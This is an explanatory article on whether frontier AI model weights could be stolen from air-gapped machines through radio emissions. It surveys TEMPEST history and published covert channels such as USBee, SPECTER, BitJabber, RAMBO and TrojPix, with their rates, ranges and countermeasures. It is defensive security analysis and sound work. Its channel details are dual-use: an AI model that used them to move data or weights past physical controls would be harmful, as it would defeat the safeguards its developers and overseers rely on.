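# Air gaps, electromagnetic emissions and the protection of frontier model weights

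## Air gaps, radio emissions and the size of a model

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer or group of computers and the outside world. Organizations use air gaps to protect data whose loss would seriously harm them. But an air-gapped machine still has cables, chips and a power supply, which give off weak radio waves as they work. In 1998, researchers showed publicly that software can shape these waves into a message that a nearby radio can receive. Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their day, may therefore worry that somebody could steal a model this way.

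On the published evidence, the keys and passwords that protect a large model are a more realistic target for theft by radio emissions than the model itself, because this method transmits data so slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed the known channels out of a data center in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The highest rate it lists for unmodified hardware sending by radio is 300,000 bits per second, at very close range. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about ten months of uninterrupted transmission. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, even at 1,000 bits per second.

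### What there is to steal

A stored AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights and gave two reasons for focusing on them over an AI company's other secrets.

A model's weights are the product of all its expensive inputs: training data, algorithmic improvements and computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses. To use the model, the thief needs enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the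 weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions and without anyone monitoring its use.

The other reason is that weights are comparatively easy to defend. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of weights. RAND assumed that the size of the weights would make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, and a slow radio channel is about the most extreme case of that assumption. The highest of RAND's five security levels, SL5, is aimed at top-priority operations by the most capable states, which presumably also have the best radio receivers.

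### What an air gap leaves in place

TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one that is physically separate from other machines and cannot connect to them by wire or wirelessly. A remote attacker cannot log in to it, and software on it cannot upload files. People still need to move data in and out, so they carry it on removable drives.

An air gap leaves the people and drives in place, along with the power cables, cooling pipes, floor and air. MIRI lists possible ways to get data out through nearly all of these, including hidden optical fiber, ultrasound, vibration in server racks, voltage signals in cooling water, and a flash drive in somebody's pocket. Several of these methods require special hardware hidden in the building. Radio requires none at the sending end, because every computer already emits weak radio signals.

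A steady current produces a steady magnetic field around its wire, and that field does not radiate. When the current changes, the magnetic field changes too, which produces a changing electric field, and the two travel away from the wire together as an electromagnetic wave. Digital electronics work by changing currents. A 0 becomes a 1 when a voltage switches from one level to another, and a modern machine does this billions of times a second on many conductors at once. According to *Tempest / Data Security*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, digital equipment cannot avoid radiating, because each switching transistor, pixel update and transaction on a data bus (the wires that carry data between parts of a computer) creates fields that spread beyond the casing.

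Abrupt switching makes the emissions worse because the sharp edge of a digital pulse contains frequencies much higher than the pulse rate. Those frequencies can make a cable resonate and act as an antenna. Kuhn and Anderson mention in *Soft Tempest* (1998) that laptop owners often heard the interference on a nearby FM radio when scrolling a window caused a burst of activity inside the machine.

### Side channels and covert channels

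That interference varied with what the laptop was doing, so a listener could in principle learn something about the work from the noise. This is a side channel if the listener gets no help from inside the machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *side channel* entry, describes an attacker who infers a secret by measuring indirect effects of a running program, such as power consumption and electromagnetic emanations.

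A covert channel relies on software inside the computer that deliberately creates an effect for somebody else to read. The term comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Even with every file and message under control, Lampson pointed out, the program could work the computer hard and then lightly, and a second program could read the pattern from the changes in speed. He used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all". The definition in NIST's *covert channel* entry also involves two cooperating parties who move information against the security policy, but it concerns channels within a single system. Air-gap researchers extend the term to a computer and a radio receiver on the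 other side of a wall.

The terms are used loosely, and MIRI calls both kinds "side channels", but the difference matters for defense. A covert sender can choose which data to send and shape the signal to stand out from the noise. An eavesdropper on a side channel gets only what the computation happens to reveal, but needs no malicious software, so even clean machines are exposed.

For a covert channel by radio to work, an attacker needs all of the following:

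- Software on the machine. With no network, it has to arrive on a removable drive, through an insider, or with the hardware or its updates.
- Access to the data. Software that cannot open the file with the weights cannot send the weights, however good its transmitter.
- A receiver in range, meaning close enough to tell the signal from the background noise.
- Time. The software has to keep running, and the receiver has to stay in place, until the last bit has arrived.

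Size affects only the last requirement. Even if a malicious program can read both a key and a model on the same machine, the attacker may still get only the key, because it is much smaller.

### TEMPEST up to 1998

American engineers found the side channel by accident. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2. According to the National Security Agency's declassified history, *TEMPEST*, a researcher testing one at a Bell laboratory noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped. When he examined the spikes more closely, he found he could read the plain text of the message.

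The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anybody could exploit this outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 meters) across from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they produced roughly 75% of the text the center had been processing. The result is striking for 1940s equipment, although teletypes were slow and their electrical pulses were large.

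Within about six months Bell had identified three leaks and suggested three remedies. Shielding encloses the machine in metal, filtering stops signals from leaving along power and signal lines, and masking covers the leaked signal with other signals. Engineers still use all three, and the radio jammers that MIRI proposes for data centers are a form of masking. But at the time, Bell's shielded mixer had trouble shedding heat and was very hard to maintain, so the Signal Corps rejected it and instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war the files were scattered or destroyed, and work on the problem stopped.

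The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, with the same model of mixer, and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. A new policy then required communications sites to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would obscure one another, or obtain a waiver. The NSA history describes the 200-foot figure as "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, and nobody had hard evidence that interception failed beyond it. Elsewhere, the history gives a range of half a mile or more in some cases for emissions through the air, about thirteen times as far. Government specialists later tested their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated.

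TEMPEST was the agency's code name for this problem. The name now also covers the standards that limit emissions, most of which remain classified. For decades the public knew very little about the problem. Kuhn and Anderson trace the public record to a brief mention in 1967 and a more detailed Swedish report in 1983. The problem drew general attention in 1985, when Wim van Eck showed that a modified television set could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Peter Smulders later showed that even shielded serial cables, which then connected computers to many of their peripherals, often leaked enough signal for their data to be read.

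All of this was eavesdropping on machines doing their normal work. Kuhn and Anderson showed that ordinary software, with no change to the hardware, can also control what a computer radiates. Malicious code could use this to encode stolen data in the emissions, and a trusted display program could use it defensively by choosing fonts that radiate less. They had no funding and only modest equipment, and they presented their attacks as what "a creative amateur eavesdropper" could manage in 1998. Later experiments extended the idea to other parts of the computer. In *USBee*, for example, Guri, Monitz and Elovici (2016) made an unmodified USB device send 20 to 80 bytes per second to a nearby receiver.

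### How fast a channel can be

A ceiling applies to all such channels, including those that nobody has invented yet. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives it as

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which information can get through reliably. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies the signal occupies. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1,000 × log₂(16), or 4,000 bits per second. If the signal is only a hundredth as strong as the noise, the capacity drops to about 14 bits per second.

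The leakage rate does not drop to zero. Lampson observed the same of his slowed-down computers: a suitable encoding will get information through as long as there is some effect, however small, though the rate may be very low. Because blocking a channel completely can be expensive, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity as a cheaper alternative if the customer can accept some leakage. MIRI applies this reasoning to data centers. Its proposed defenses tolerate a few thousand bits per second of possible leakage, which it expects to make them far cheaper than defenses meant to prevent all leakage. This tradeoff is sensible for protecting a large model but would be a poor one for something as small as a cryptographic key.

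Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of 10, 20 dB is a factor of 100, and 60 dB is a factor of a million. Decibels are convenient because successive losses add. If a wall lets through a hundredth of a signal's power (20 dB of attenuation) and a metal cabinet lets through a thousandth (30 dB), together they attenuate the signal by 50 dB, leaving one part in 100,000 of its power.

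Signal-to-noise ratios use the same scale, with negative values where the noise is stronger than the signal. MIRI calculates that limiting a one-gigahertz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second requires a ratio of about −62 dB, which means the signal is less than a millionth as strong as the noise. MIRI notes that some existing shielded enclosures have tested at about 100 dB of attenuation over a wide range of radio frequencies. Attenuation alone doesn't determine the signal-to-noise ratio, which also depends on how strong the signal was before it reached the shield and how much noise surrounds the receiver. Still, 100 dB of attenuation leaves only a ten-billionth of the original power, which severely limits a transmitter that was already weak.

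Distance also weakens the signal. In open space the power spreads over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius, so a receiver at 2 meters gets a quarter of the power it would at 1 meter (a loss of 6 dB), and a receiver at 10 meters gets a hundredth (20 dB). This inverse-square rule is only a first approximation indoors. Very close to the source, the fields fall off faster than the rule predicts, and walls weaken the signal further. Signals that get onto a power line or a water pipe can travel farther because they do not spread out in all directions. The range can be a mile or more, according to the NSA history.

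### One terabyte as a yardstick

The time needed to steal a model depends on its size, which the developers of the leading closed models have not disclosed. RAND described frontier weights as reaching terabytes, but for GPT-4 it could cite only an outside estimate. Sizes are known with more certainty for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

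That is a little over half a byte per weight, which is possible because the weights are quantized, as Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, indicates. Quantized weights are stored with fewer digits than was usual for most of the history of such models. The number of bits per weight makes a large difference to a model's size. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 问舟 (2026) put that model's size at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes with 4, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT Home.

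One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is therefore a convenient reference size, and if anything a generous one to the thief of a very large model. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the rate:

transfer time = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8,000,000,000 seconds

That is about 254 years. The time grows in proportion to the file's size, so Kimi K3 at its published size would take about 396 years. Smaller models are less safe because they take less time to send. In MIRI's example, a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would take more than three years at 5,000 bits per second. All these figures assume the channel runs day and night without errors or repeats, so a real transfer would take longer.

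To illustrate the effect of distance, suppose a channel 1,000 hertz wide has a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at 1 meter, the noise is the same everywhere, and the signal weakens according to the inverse-square law alone.

| Receiver distance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Highest possible rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 15 | 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
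| 10 meters | 0.15 | about 200 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | about 1,260 years |
| 100 meters | 0.0015 | about 2 bits per second | 2 minutes | about 117,000 years |

A stronger signal or less background noise would raise every rate in the table, and a single concrete wall might lower them all. Real receivers also fall short of the theoretical maximum, especially at 100 meters, where the signal in this example is far below the noise.

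## USBee: an ordinary USB drive as a radio transmitter

The transmitter in the table above is imaginary, but Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel described a real one in August 2016. Their program, USBee, makes an ordinary USB drive send data by radio without changing the drive's hardware or built-in software. It sends 20 to 80 bytes, or 160 to 640 bits, per second. At those rates, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes less than two seconds, and sending a one-terabyte model takes centuries. Guri and colleagues gave the same rates when they presented the work at a peer-reviewed conference in Auckland that December.

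### COTTONMOUTH, the plug with a radio inside

The US National Security Agency had a USB transmitter years earlier. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published pages from a catalog of spying equipment that the agency wrote in 2008 and 2009 for its hacking unit. (Guri and colleagues credit the leak to Edward Snowden, but the source is still unknown.) The catalog lists the transmitter as COTTONMOUTH-I. Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduced the full entry in *COTTONMOUTH-I* (2014).

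COTTONMOUTH-I looks like a normal USB plug but contains a small processor, a USB hub and a radio transceiver. An operator can use the radio to bring data out, send commands in and load attack software onto the computer. One version came permanently attached to a keyboard. The agency listed the device as available from January 2009, at $1,015,000 for 50 units, or $20,300 each. Guri and colleagues mention TURNIPSCHOOL, a $20 imitation that hackers built into a USB cable in 2015.

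A hardware implant has a drawback: someone has to get it into the building. According to The New York Times' *NSA radio software can pry open computers* (2014), in most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to physically insert the agency's radio hardware. The same report describes briefcase-sized relay stations that could pick up the signal miles away, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show* puts the distance for COTTONMOUTH-I at up to eight miles. That figure is hard to check because the catalog entry gives no distance, and a separate entry for the transceiver inside the plug, in Schneier on Security's *HOWLERMONKEY*, describes it only as short to medium range.

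USBee needs no special plug, so a search of the hardware would find nothing wrong. The drive it transmits through may be one that the organization bought and approved itself. But a USB drive is a poor radio compared with a purpose-built transceiver. USBee also only sends, so nobody outside can give it new instructions or ask it to repeat a lost byte. The attacker still has to get the software onto the machine.

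### How writing a file produces radio waves

A USB 2.0 cable contains four wires. One supplies power, one is the electrical ground, and the other two carry the data. The data wires are at opposite voltages, so when one is high the other is low. To send a 0, the computer swaps the two voltages. To send a 1, it leaves them unchanged for the length of one bit. All USB 2.0 equipment uses this encoding, so the contents of a file determine when the voltages switch as the computer writes it to the drive.

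Each swap changes the current in the wires, and a changing current radiates. The 0s and 1s in an ordinary file follow no regular pattern, so the swaps come at irregular moments and the energy spreads thinly over many frequencies. A program that chooses what to write can make the swaps regular, which concentrates the energy so that a receiver can distinguish it from the background. The program can encode a message by varying the switching over time. Because the file itself is filler, somebody who opened it would not find the stolen password in readable form, which limits what a defender can learn by scanning files on USB drives.

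USB cables make poor antennas. Bari, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* that the two data wires are twisted together and carry opposite signals, so their emissions largely cancel, and that a foil wrapping blocks much of the rest. The group, at Purdue University, found no significant emission from an intact USB mouse cable. USBee still got a detectable signal from unmodified equipment, probably in part because it uses the 480-million-bit-per-second mode of USB 2.0, which is 40 times as fast as the mode Bari and colleagues tested. The other reason is that USBee shapes its own signal.

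USBee can use only data that flows from the computer to the device, because that is the data the malicious program controls. WeLiveSecurity (2016), the news site of the security company ESET, reports that some cameras receive no data from the computer, so USBee cannot use them. Flash drives and external disks work well. USBee cannot transmit from a server with nothing plugged into its USB ports.

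In the time USBee takes to send one bit by radio at its best rate, the USB cable could carry 750,000 bits normally. A receiver needs time to tell a weak signal from noise, so each radio bit has to last much longer than a bit on the cable.

### What the experiment measured

Guri and colleagues received the signal with a laptop, free software and a $30 software-defined radio, a simple radio that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. Their best rate with this equipment was 80 bytes per second. An intelligence service could afford a better antenna and a more sensitive receiver, so this result is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

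USBee needs no administrator rights, only permission to create a file on the USB device, which many ordinary programs have and routinely use. An attacker can therefore transmit from a machine without taking full control of it, but would still need administrator rights to read a key restricted to administrators.

Guri and colleagues write that they built their receiver to examine reception quality, error rate and effective distance, but they report neither an error rate nor a distance. They say only that the receiver is "nearby" or "a short distance away". They do not list the USB devices they tried or report any test through a wall. Their only evidence for reception is the overall data rate and a plot of one correctly received byte.

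These omissions make the reported rate hard to interpret. Guri told SC Media in *Creating a buzz* that the actual speed depends on the distance to the receiver, the receiver itself and other factors. The paper does not explain whether the range from 20 to 80 bytes per second reflects different distances.

Published figures for USBee's data rate also differ. The highest rate in the original paper is 640 bits per second, or 80 bytes per second. *xLED* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017), a paper on signaling with the lights on network equipment, lists USBee at 4,800 bits per second in a table of earlier channels. That is seven and a half times as high, and *xLED* gives no reason for the difference. It may be a simple slip, because 80 bytes per second is 4,800 bytes per minute. The original figure is safer to use because it comes from the description of the experiment itself.

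### Nine feet or thirty

Sources outside the paper give several different ranges. Ben-Gurion University's announcement, *BGU Researchers Demonstrate How Data Can Be Stolen From Isolated “Air-Gapped” Computers*, gives a range of up to 30 feet, which it rounds to 10 meters. Help Net Security's *USBee makes USB devices transmit data from air-gapped computers* puts the receiver up to nine feet (2.7 meters) away, or farther if the USB device has a cable that can act as an antenna. IBTimes UK's *New covert malware uses USB drives to jump airgaps* also gives nine feet for a small thumb drive and about 26 feet (8 meters) for a device with a cable.

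The cable probably accounts for most of the disagreement about range. A thumb drive plugged straight into a computer has only a few centimeters of metal to radiate from, while an external disk on a cable has much more. The 26-foot and 30-foot figures are close enough that they could describe the same setup, although the university does not mention a cable and its headline refers to a typical flash drive. By the inverse-square law, the cable would have to make the signal about eleven times as powerful to extend the range from nine feet to 30, which seems plausible for a makeshift antenna.

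A video gives the 30-foot figure some support. According to SC Media, it shows the researchers receiving a transmission at about that distance with a simple antenna. Guri said the signals were still strong there and that "we can assume" better antennas would receive them from farther away. So 30 feet is the greatest distance the researchers showed, and they did not find where reception fails. None of the sources gives a data rate or an error count for any of these distances.

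No single range would hold for every room. Bari and colleagues cut one data wire in a USB keyboard's cable and soldered it back, which left a small stub of metal that worked as an antenna. They recorded the emissions from 70 different keystrokes. On an open driveway, they identified every keystroke at 3 meters and between 68 and 70 at 3.8 meters. From outside a building, they could identify keystrokes reliably at up to 9.4 meters. In a corridor outside an office, they identified every keystroke at 12 meters with a 14-centimeter wall in the way. They suggest that electronics in the office picked up the signal and carried it farther, and that the corridor helped guide it.

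This attack was different because it used a side channel from a damaged cable. The conditions also helped the eavesdropper, since a wire from the keyboard gave the recording equipment the timing of each keystroke, which a spy in the corridor would have to work out from the noise. The distances therefore don't apply to USBee. But with the same keyboard and method, the range tripled when the surroundings changed. Somebody planning a defense should treat nine feet as the result for a single arrangement and expect a well-equipped attacker to exceed 30 feet.

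### What 80 bytes per second can steal

At USBee's highest rate, the transfer time for one terabyte is:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 80 bytes per second = 12,500,000,000 seconds

That is about 396 years, or nearly 1,600 years at 20 bytes per second. In a year of uninterrupted transmission at the higher rate, an attacker would collect about 2.5 billion bytes, or 0.25% of the model. Even at the doubtful figure of 4,800 bits per second, the transfer would take 53 years.

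A smaller model would take less time to steal, but still too long. MIRI's example of 70 billion weights at one byte each would take about 28 years to transmit at 80 bytes per second. By then the model would have no value as a frontier system, and the infected computer would probably have been scrapped long before.

Small secrets take much less time to send. A 256-bit key takes 0.4 seconds at the highest rate and 1.6 seconds at the lowest. Guri's own examples were also small. SC Media quotes him as saying that USBee could send "4096 encryption keys in a matter of seconds", but he presumably meant one 4,096-bit key, which would take 6.4 seconds. Sending 4,096 separate 256-bit keys would take 27 minutes. He also said that an hour of recorded typing would take about a minute. At 80 bytes per second, USBee could send 4,800 characters in that time, a reasonable amount for an hour of intermittent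 typing.

An attacker who steals the key to a model's weights this way still has to get the encrypted weights out by another route.

### The countermeasures

Guri and colleagues discuss three defenses: keeping receivers away, watching what programs write, and shielding the equipment.

The first uses zones, restricted areas around sensitive computers where other electronic equipment is banned. The university gives the same advice and adds that insulating partition walls may shorten the range. Zones are cheap and work however sophisticated the software is, but Guri and colleagues concede that keeping receivers away from computers is not always feasible. A visitor or an insider can carry a $30 radio in a bag or pocket. Choosing the size of the zone is also difficult, as it was with the 200-foot rule of the 1950s, because nobody has published the distance at which USBee stops working. A 30-foot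 zone around a computer with a USB drive would leave no margin.

Monitoring means looking for the traces that USBee leaves on the computer, such as a program that keeps creating and writing temporary files. Guri and colleagues warn that this can produce many false alarms, since much legitimate software does the same. I/O monitoring (logging what each program reads and writes) would work best against the least realistic attack, because a program that wrote filler to a drive day and night for years would be hard to overlook. A program that sent only a key would be harder to detect, since it would finish in under two seconds and its few writes would look like any other program saving a file.

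Eight years later, in *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) returned to the limits of monitoring and pointed out that malware with high privileges can bypass detection software on the same machine. USBee can run without such privileges, but an attacker who has them can use them to hide it. Listening for suspicious radio signals with a receiver outside the computer avoids this weakness, but ordinary computers and screens emit so much that false alarms are again common. Guri also recommends turning off ports that nobody needs. This is probably the most effective of these measures against USBee, since it removes the transmitter. It also removes functions, which he gives as a reason why such hardening is less practical on a wide scale, but a server that needs no USB drive loses very little.

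To weaken the signal itself, Guri and colleagues suggest shielding the USB components with an enclosure or designing them to emit less. They mention that USB testing already includes a scan for emissions above the permitted limits, but the ordinary devices that USBee can exploit have presumably passed it. Passing does not make a device safe, because the limits exist to control emissions in general, and a sensitive receiver a few meters away can still read a signal that is well within them.

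USBee did not test any shielding, but the Purdue experiments give an idea of what it can do. Bari and colleagues wrapped a repaired USB cable in eight layers of aluminum foil, which reduced the emissions by up to 30 dB without eliminating them. The concrete wall in their tests weakened the signal by roughly 20 to 30 dB. Under the inverse-square law alone, a loss of 30 dB would shrink a 10-meter range to about 30 centimeters, so a modest shield can make a small zone much more effective. This is the best case and assumes that the attacker does not bring a better receiver.

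### SPECTER: signaling with USB power

USB also supplies power, and a computer can suspend or disable an attached device. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) showed that malicious software can use these controls as a signal. The attack puts none of the stolen data into USB transfers, so software that watches for strange writes to USB drives, as Guri and colleagues proposed, would not detect it.

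Choi and colleagues at Korea University tried three ways of receiving the signal. In the first, a phone charged from the infected computer, and the charging switched on and off to represent the bits. This worked at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. Reading the bits required an app controlled by the attacker on the Android phone, and a person watching the charging symbol on the iPhone.

The second method relies on a person or camera seeing a device change its behavior. A mouse on a Windows laptop gave the best result, 1 bit per second. The mouse stopped working and went dark when the software disabled it. A webcam and a USB hub reached 0.25 bits per second. A keyboard gave no repeatable signal, and a wireless headset adapter kept playing audio throughout. None of the five devices worked as a signal on the Ubuntu desktop.

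The third method, radio, is the least developed. With the antenna touching the USB cable, Choi and colleagues correctly received one message of 6 bits and another of 48 bits, which is less than a fifth of a 256-bit key. They did not measure an error rate or try the antenna at greater distances, and their speeds of 0.2 to 1.0 bits per second cover only the phones and the visible devices. The radio experiment shows that a signal exists near the cable, but not whether anyone could use it from across a room.

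| | COTTONMOUTH-I | USBee | SPECTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs at the computer | A plug with a radio inside | Software that can write to a USB device | Software with administrator rights, and a device that responds to power control |
| Published rate | None | 160 to 640 bits per second | 0.2 to 1.0 bits per second, not by radio |
| Reported radio range | Up to 8 miles, in the press | 9 to 30 feet, outside the paper | Antenna in contact with the cable |
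| Time for a 256-bit key | Unknown | 0.4 to 1.6 seconds | 4 to 21 minutes |
| Time for 1 terabyte | Unknown | About 400 to 1,600 years | About 250,000 to 1.3 million years |

SPECTER is a worse channel than USBee in most respects. It is at least 160 times slower, which is why Choi and colleagues aim it at short secrets such as keys and passwords. It also needs administrator rights, and people may notice it. Phones may light up, the computer may show notifications, and a mouse that repeatedly stops working will annoy its user, so the attacker may have to wait until nobody is there.

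The attack still matters for defense because it works with harmless devices that an organization has approved. Neither a list of permitted USB devices nor a filter on the data they receive stops it. Choi and colleagues suggest logging each time a computer suspends, disables or re-enables a USB device, and keeping personal phones away from sensitive machines. They have not tested a detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker with administrator rights may be able to tamper with monitoring on the same machine. Banning phones from the charging port does not depend on that monitoring and removes the one receiver that worked on both of their computers.

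## Memory buses and video cables: faster channels since 2020

SPECTER is slower than USBee, but other researchers have built radio channels hundreds or thousands of times faster than USBee, again using only software on ordinary computers. Two of the experiments below transmit from the computer's memory, and the third transmits from the cable to its monitor. At the highest published rate, sending one terabyte would take about 11 days, compared with 396 years for USBee. But the researchers reached that rate in short tests on a desktop monitor, and an AI server can run without a monitor.

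### BitJabber: 300,000 bits per second from memory

A computer keeps the data it is working on in memory chips, which exchange data with the processor over the memory bus. A clock signal that repeats hundreds of millions of times a second synchronizes them. This signal radiates, and its radiation changes slightly when a program reads from or writes to memory. Every program uses memory, so every program affects the computer's emissions.

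In their 2020 paper *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used this effect to send data from two Dell desktops in an ordinary office, with the usual interference from phones, radio stations and other electronics. The sending program needed only normal user rights. With the antenna close to the computer, the program sent 300,000 bits per second, and just under 1% of the bits arrived wrong. At 100,000 bits per second, the error rate fell to about 0.25%.

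The researchers then moved the receiver into the next office, behind a concrete wall 15 centimeters thick, with the computer half a meter from the wall on the other side. The program still sent 100,000 bits per second, with just under 0.5% of the bits wrong. They did not report testing 300,000 bits per second through the wall.

With the computers in their metal cases, the signal was usable only up to about 3 meters away. When the researchers replaced a metal panel with tempered glass, they easily received strong signals from more than 8 meters. They give no data rate for either distance, so the figure of 300,000 bits per second applies only to an antenna beside the machine.

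BitJabber worked despite a feature of many computers that varies their clock speed slightly. This spreads the emitted energy across more frequencies, which makes it weaker at any one of them and helps the computers meet legal limits on interference. The variation usually follows a simple repeating pattern. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable pattern would make their attack much harder, but this would require new hardware.

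Zhan and colleagues also repeated an older attack, GSMem, for comparison. Guri and others published GSMem in 2015. It sends 1,000 bits per second from the same component, so USBee was not the fastest radio channel of its day. Guri and his colleagues had reported an error rate of 0.087%. Zhan and colleagues measured 4.7% on one of the Dell computers and 38% through the wall, where random guessing would give 50%. They attributed the difference between 0.087% and 4.7% to a cheaper receiver and more realistic background noise. BitJabber's own results could also be worse if someone else tested it in another building.

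### RAMBO: slower, with better evidence on distance

Data rates have not risen steadily. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), published four years after BitJabber, also used memory as the transmitter but reached only 1,000 bits per second. Since the component is the same, most of the difference probably comes from how the two programs encode the data. At 5,000 bits per second and above, RAMBO's signal became too weak to read reliably, and usually more than 5% of the bits were wrong.

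RAMBO is still useful because Guri measured it at a series of distances, on three desktop PCs:

| Rate | Greatest distance tested with a working signal | Wrong bits at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | 3 meters | 2% to 4% |
| 200 bits per second | 4.5 meters | 3% to 4%, on two of the three PCs |
| 100 bits per second | 7 meters | None |

An attacker can therefore receive data from farther away by taking longer to transmit it, as the Shannon–Hartley theorem would suggest. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 30 dB at 1 meter to 8 dB at 7 meters, a loss of 22 dB. The inverse-square law alone predicts a loss of 17 dB, so in this room it somewhat overestimated the signal an attacker could receive at 7 meters.

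At an error rate of 3%, about 8 bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong, and even one wrong bit makes the key useless until it is corrected. The sender has to add extra bits that let the receiver find and repair the errors. If errors strike bits at random, the theoretical minimum for these extra bits is about 19% of the channel's capacity when 3% of the bits are wrong, and about 8% when 1% are.

Guri does not state what privileges the program needs. BitJabber needed only those of a normal user on similar machines, so the same is probably true of RAMBO. RAMBO also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, with an error rate below 1%. Data centers commonly use virtual machines to keep programs apart, but a program inside one can still affect the physical memory. Guri warns that a heavy workload on the real computer, or memory activity in another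 virtual machine, might interrupt the signal.

A copper enclosure blocked RAMBO's signal. Every method Guri tried for detecting unusual memory use in software gave many false alarms, because hundreds of legitimate processes constantly read and write memory.

### TrojPix: 8.1 million bits per second from a video cable

The fastest of the three channels comes from Shandong University in China. In *TrojPix*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues transmitted data through emissions from the cable between a computer and its monitor. The Hacker News publicized the attack in July 2026 in *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*.

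A digital video cable carries the whole picture to the monitor, typically 60 times a second, even when nothing on the screen changes. The colors of the pixels determine the pattern of voltages in the cable, which determines what the cable radiates. TrojPix changes the colors so slightly that none of the 50 volunteers who compared the screen before and after noticed a difference.

Video cables transmit better than memory because they run outside the computer's metal case and, at half a meter to 5 meters, are long enough to work as passable antennas. Earlier attacks had already exploited them. According to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AirHopper, from 2014, sent 480 bits per second over 7 meters, and the later TEMPEST-LoRa sent 21,600 bits per second and reached 87.5 meters. However, TEMPEST-LoRa visibly disturbed the picture on the screen.

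In most of the TrojPix tests, the receiver was 20 meters from the monitor. Across 15 cables and 12 monitors, about 99% of the bits arrived correctly, and error correction repaired the rest. The make of the equipment hardly mattered. At 10 meters, a concrete wall 30 centimeters thick reduced the share of correct bits only from 99.96% to 99.14%.

TrojPix reached its peak of 8.1 million bits per second at 20 meters, with about 0.8% of the bits wrong before correction. The evidence that it can sustain that rate is weak. In the longest file transfer that Zhang and colleagues report, it sent 10 megabytes over 10 meters without an error in 41.6 seconds, which is about 2 million bits per second, or a quarter of the peak. They expect better receivers to raise the peak.

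TrojPix's greatest reported distance is 208 meters, but there the researchers recovered only a single packet, outdoors, and gave no rate. The researchers measured the peak rate and the maximum range separately, as The Hacker News pointed out. The farthest distance with a published error rate is 120 meters, where about 9% of the bits were wrong. Correcting that many random errors would take at least 44% of the capacity, so a transfer would be possible but much slower.

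When Zhang and colleagues compare TrojPix with BitJabber, they list BitJabber at 300,000 bits per second and 3 meters, but the BitJabber experiments never demonstrated that rate at that distance. Comparison tables like this make most channels look better than they did in the experiments.

TrojPix needs no administrator rights, but the monitor must be switched on and connected by cable. One version shows a black screen, so the monitor seems to be off while the cable transmits. The other hides the data in whatever is already on the screen. Both stop as soon as somebody touches the mouse or keyboard.

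Zhang and colleagues wrapped the cable in four materials as extra shielding. Even with the best of them, a tinned copper mesh, 91% of the bits arrived correctly at 20 meters. They recommend replacing the cable with a connection that does not leak in this way, such as optical fiber.

### What the new rates do to the size argument

The three experiments compare as follows. As before, the transfer times assume uninterrupted transmission without errors.

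| | RAMBO | BitJabber | TrojPix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What emits the signal | Memory | Memory | Video cable |
| Highest rate, in bits per second | 1,000 | 300,000 | 8,100,000 |
| Distance at that rate | Up to 3 meters | Antenna close to the computer | 20 meters |
| Wrong bits at that rate | 0% to 4% | Just under 1% | About 0.8% |
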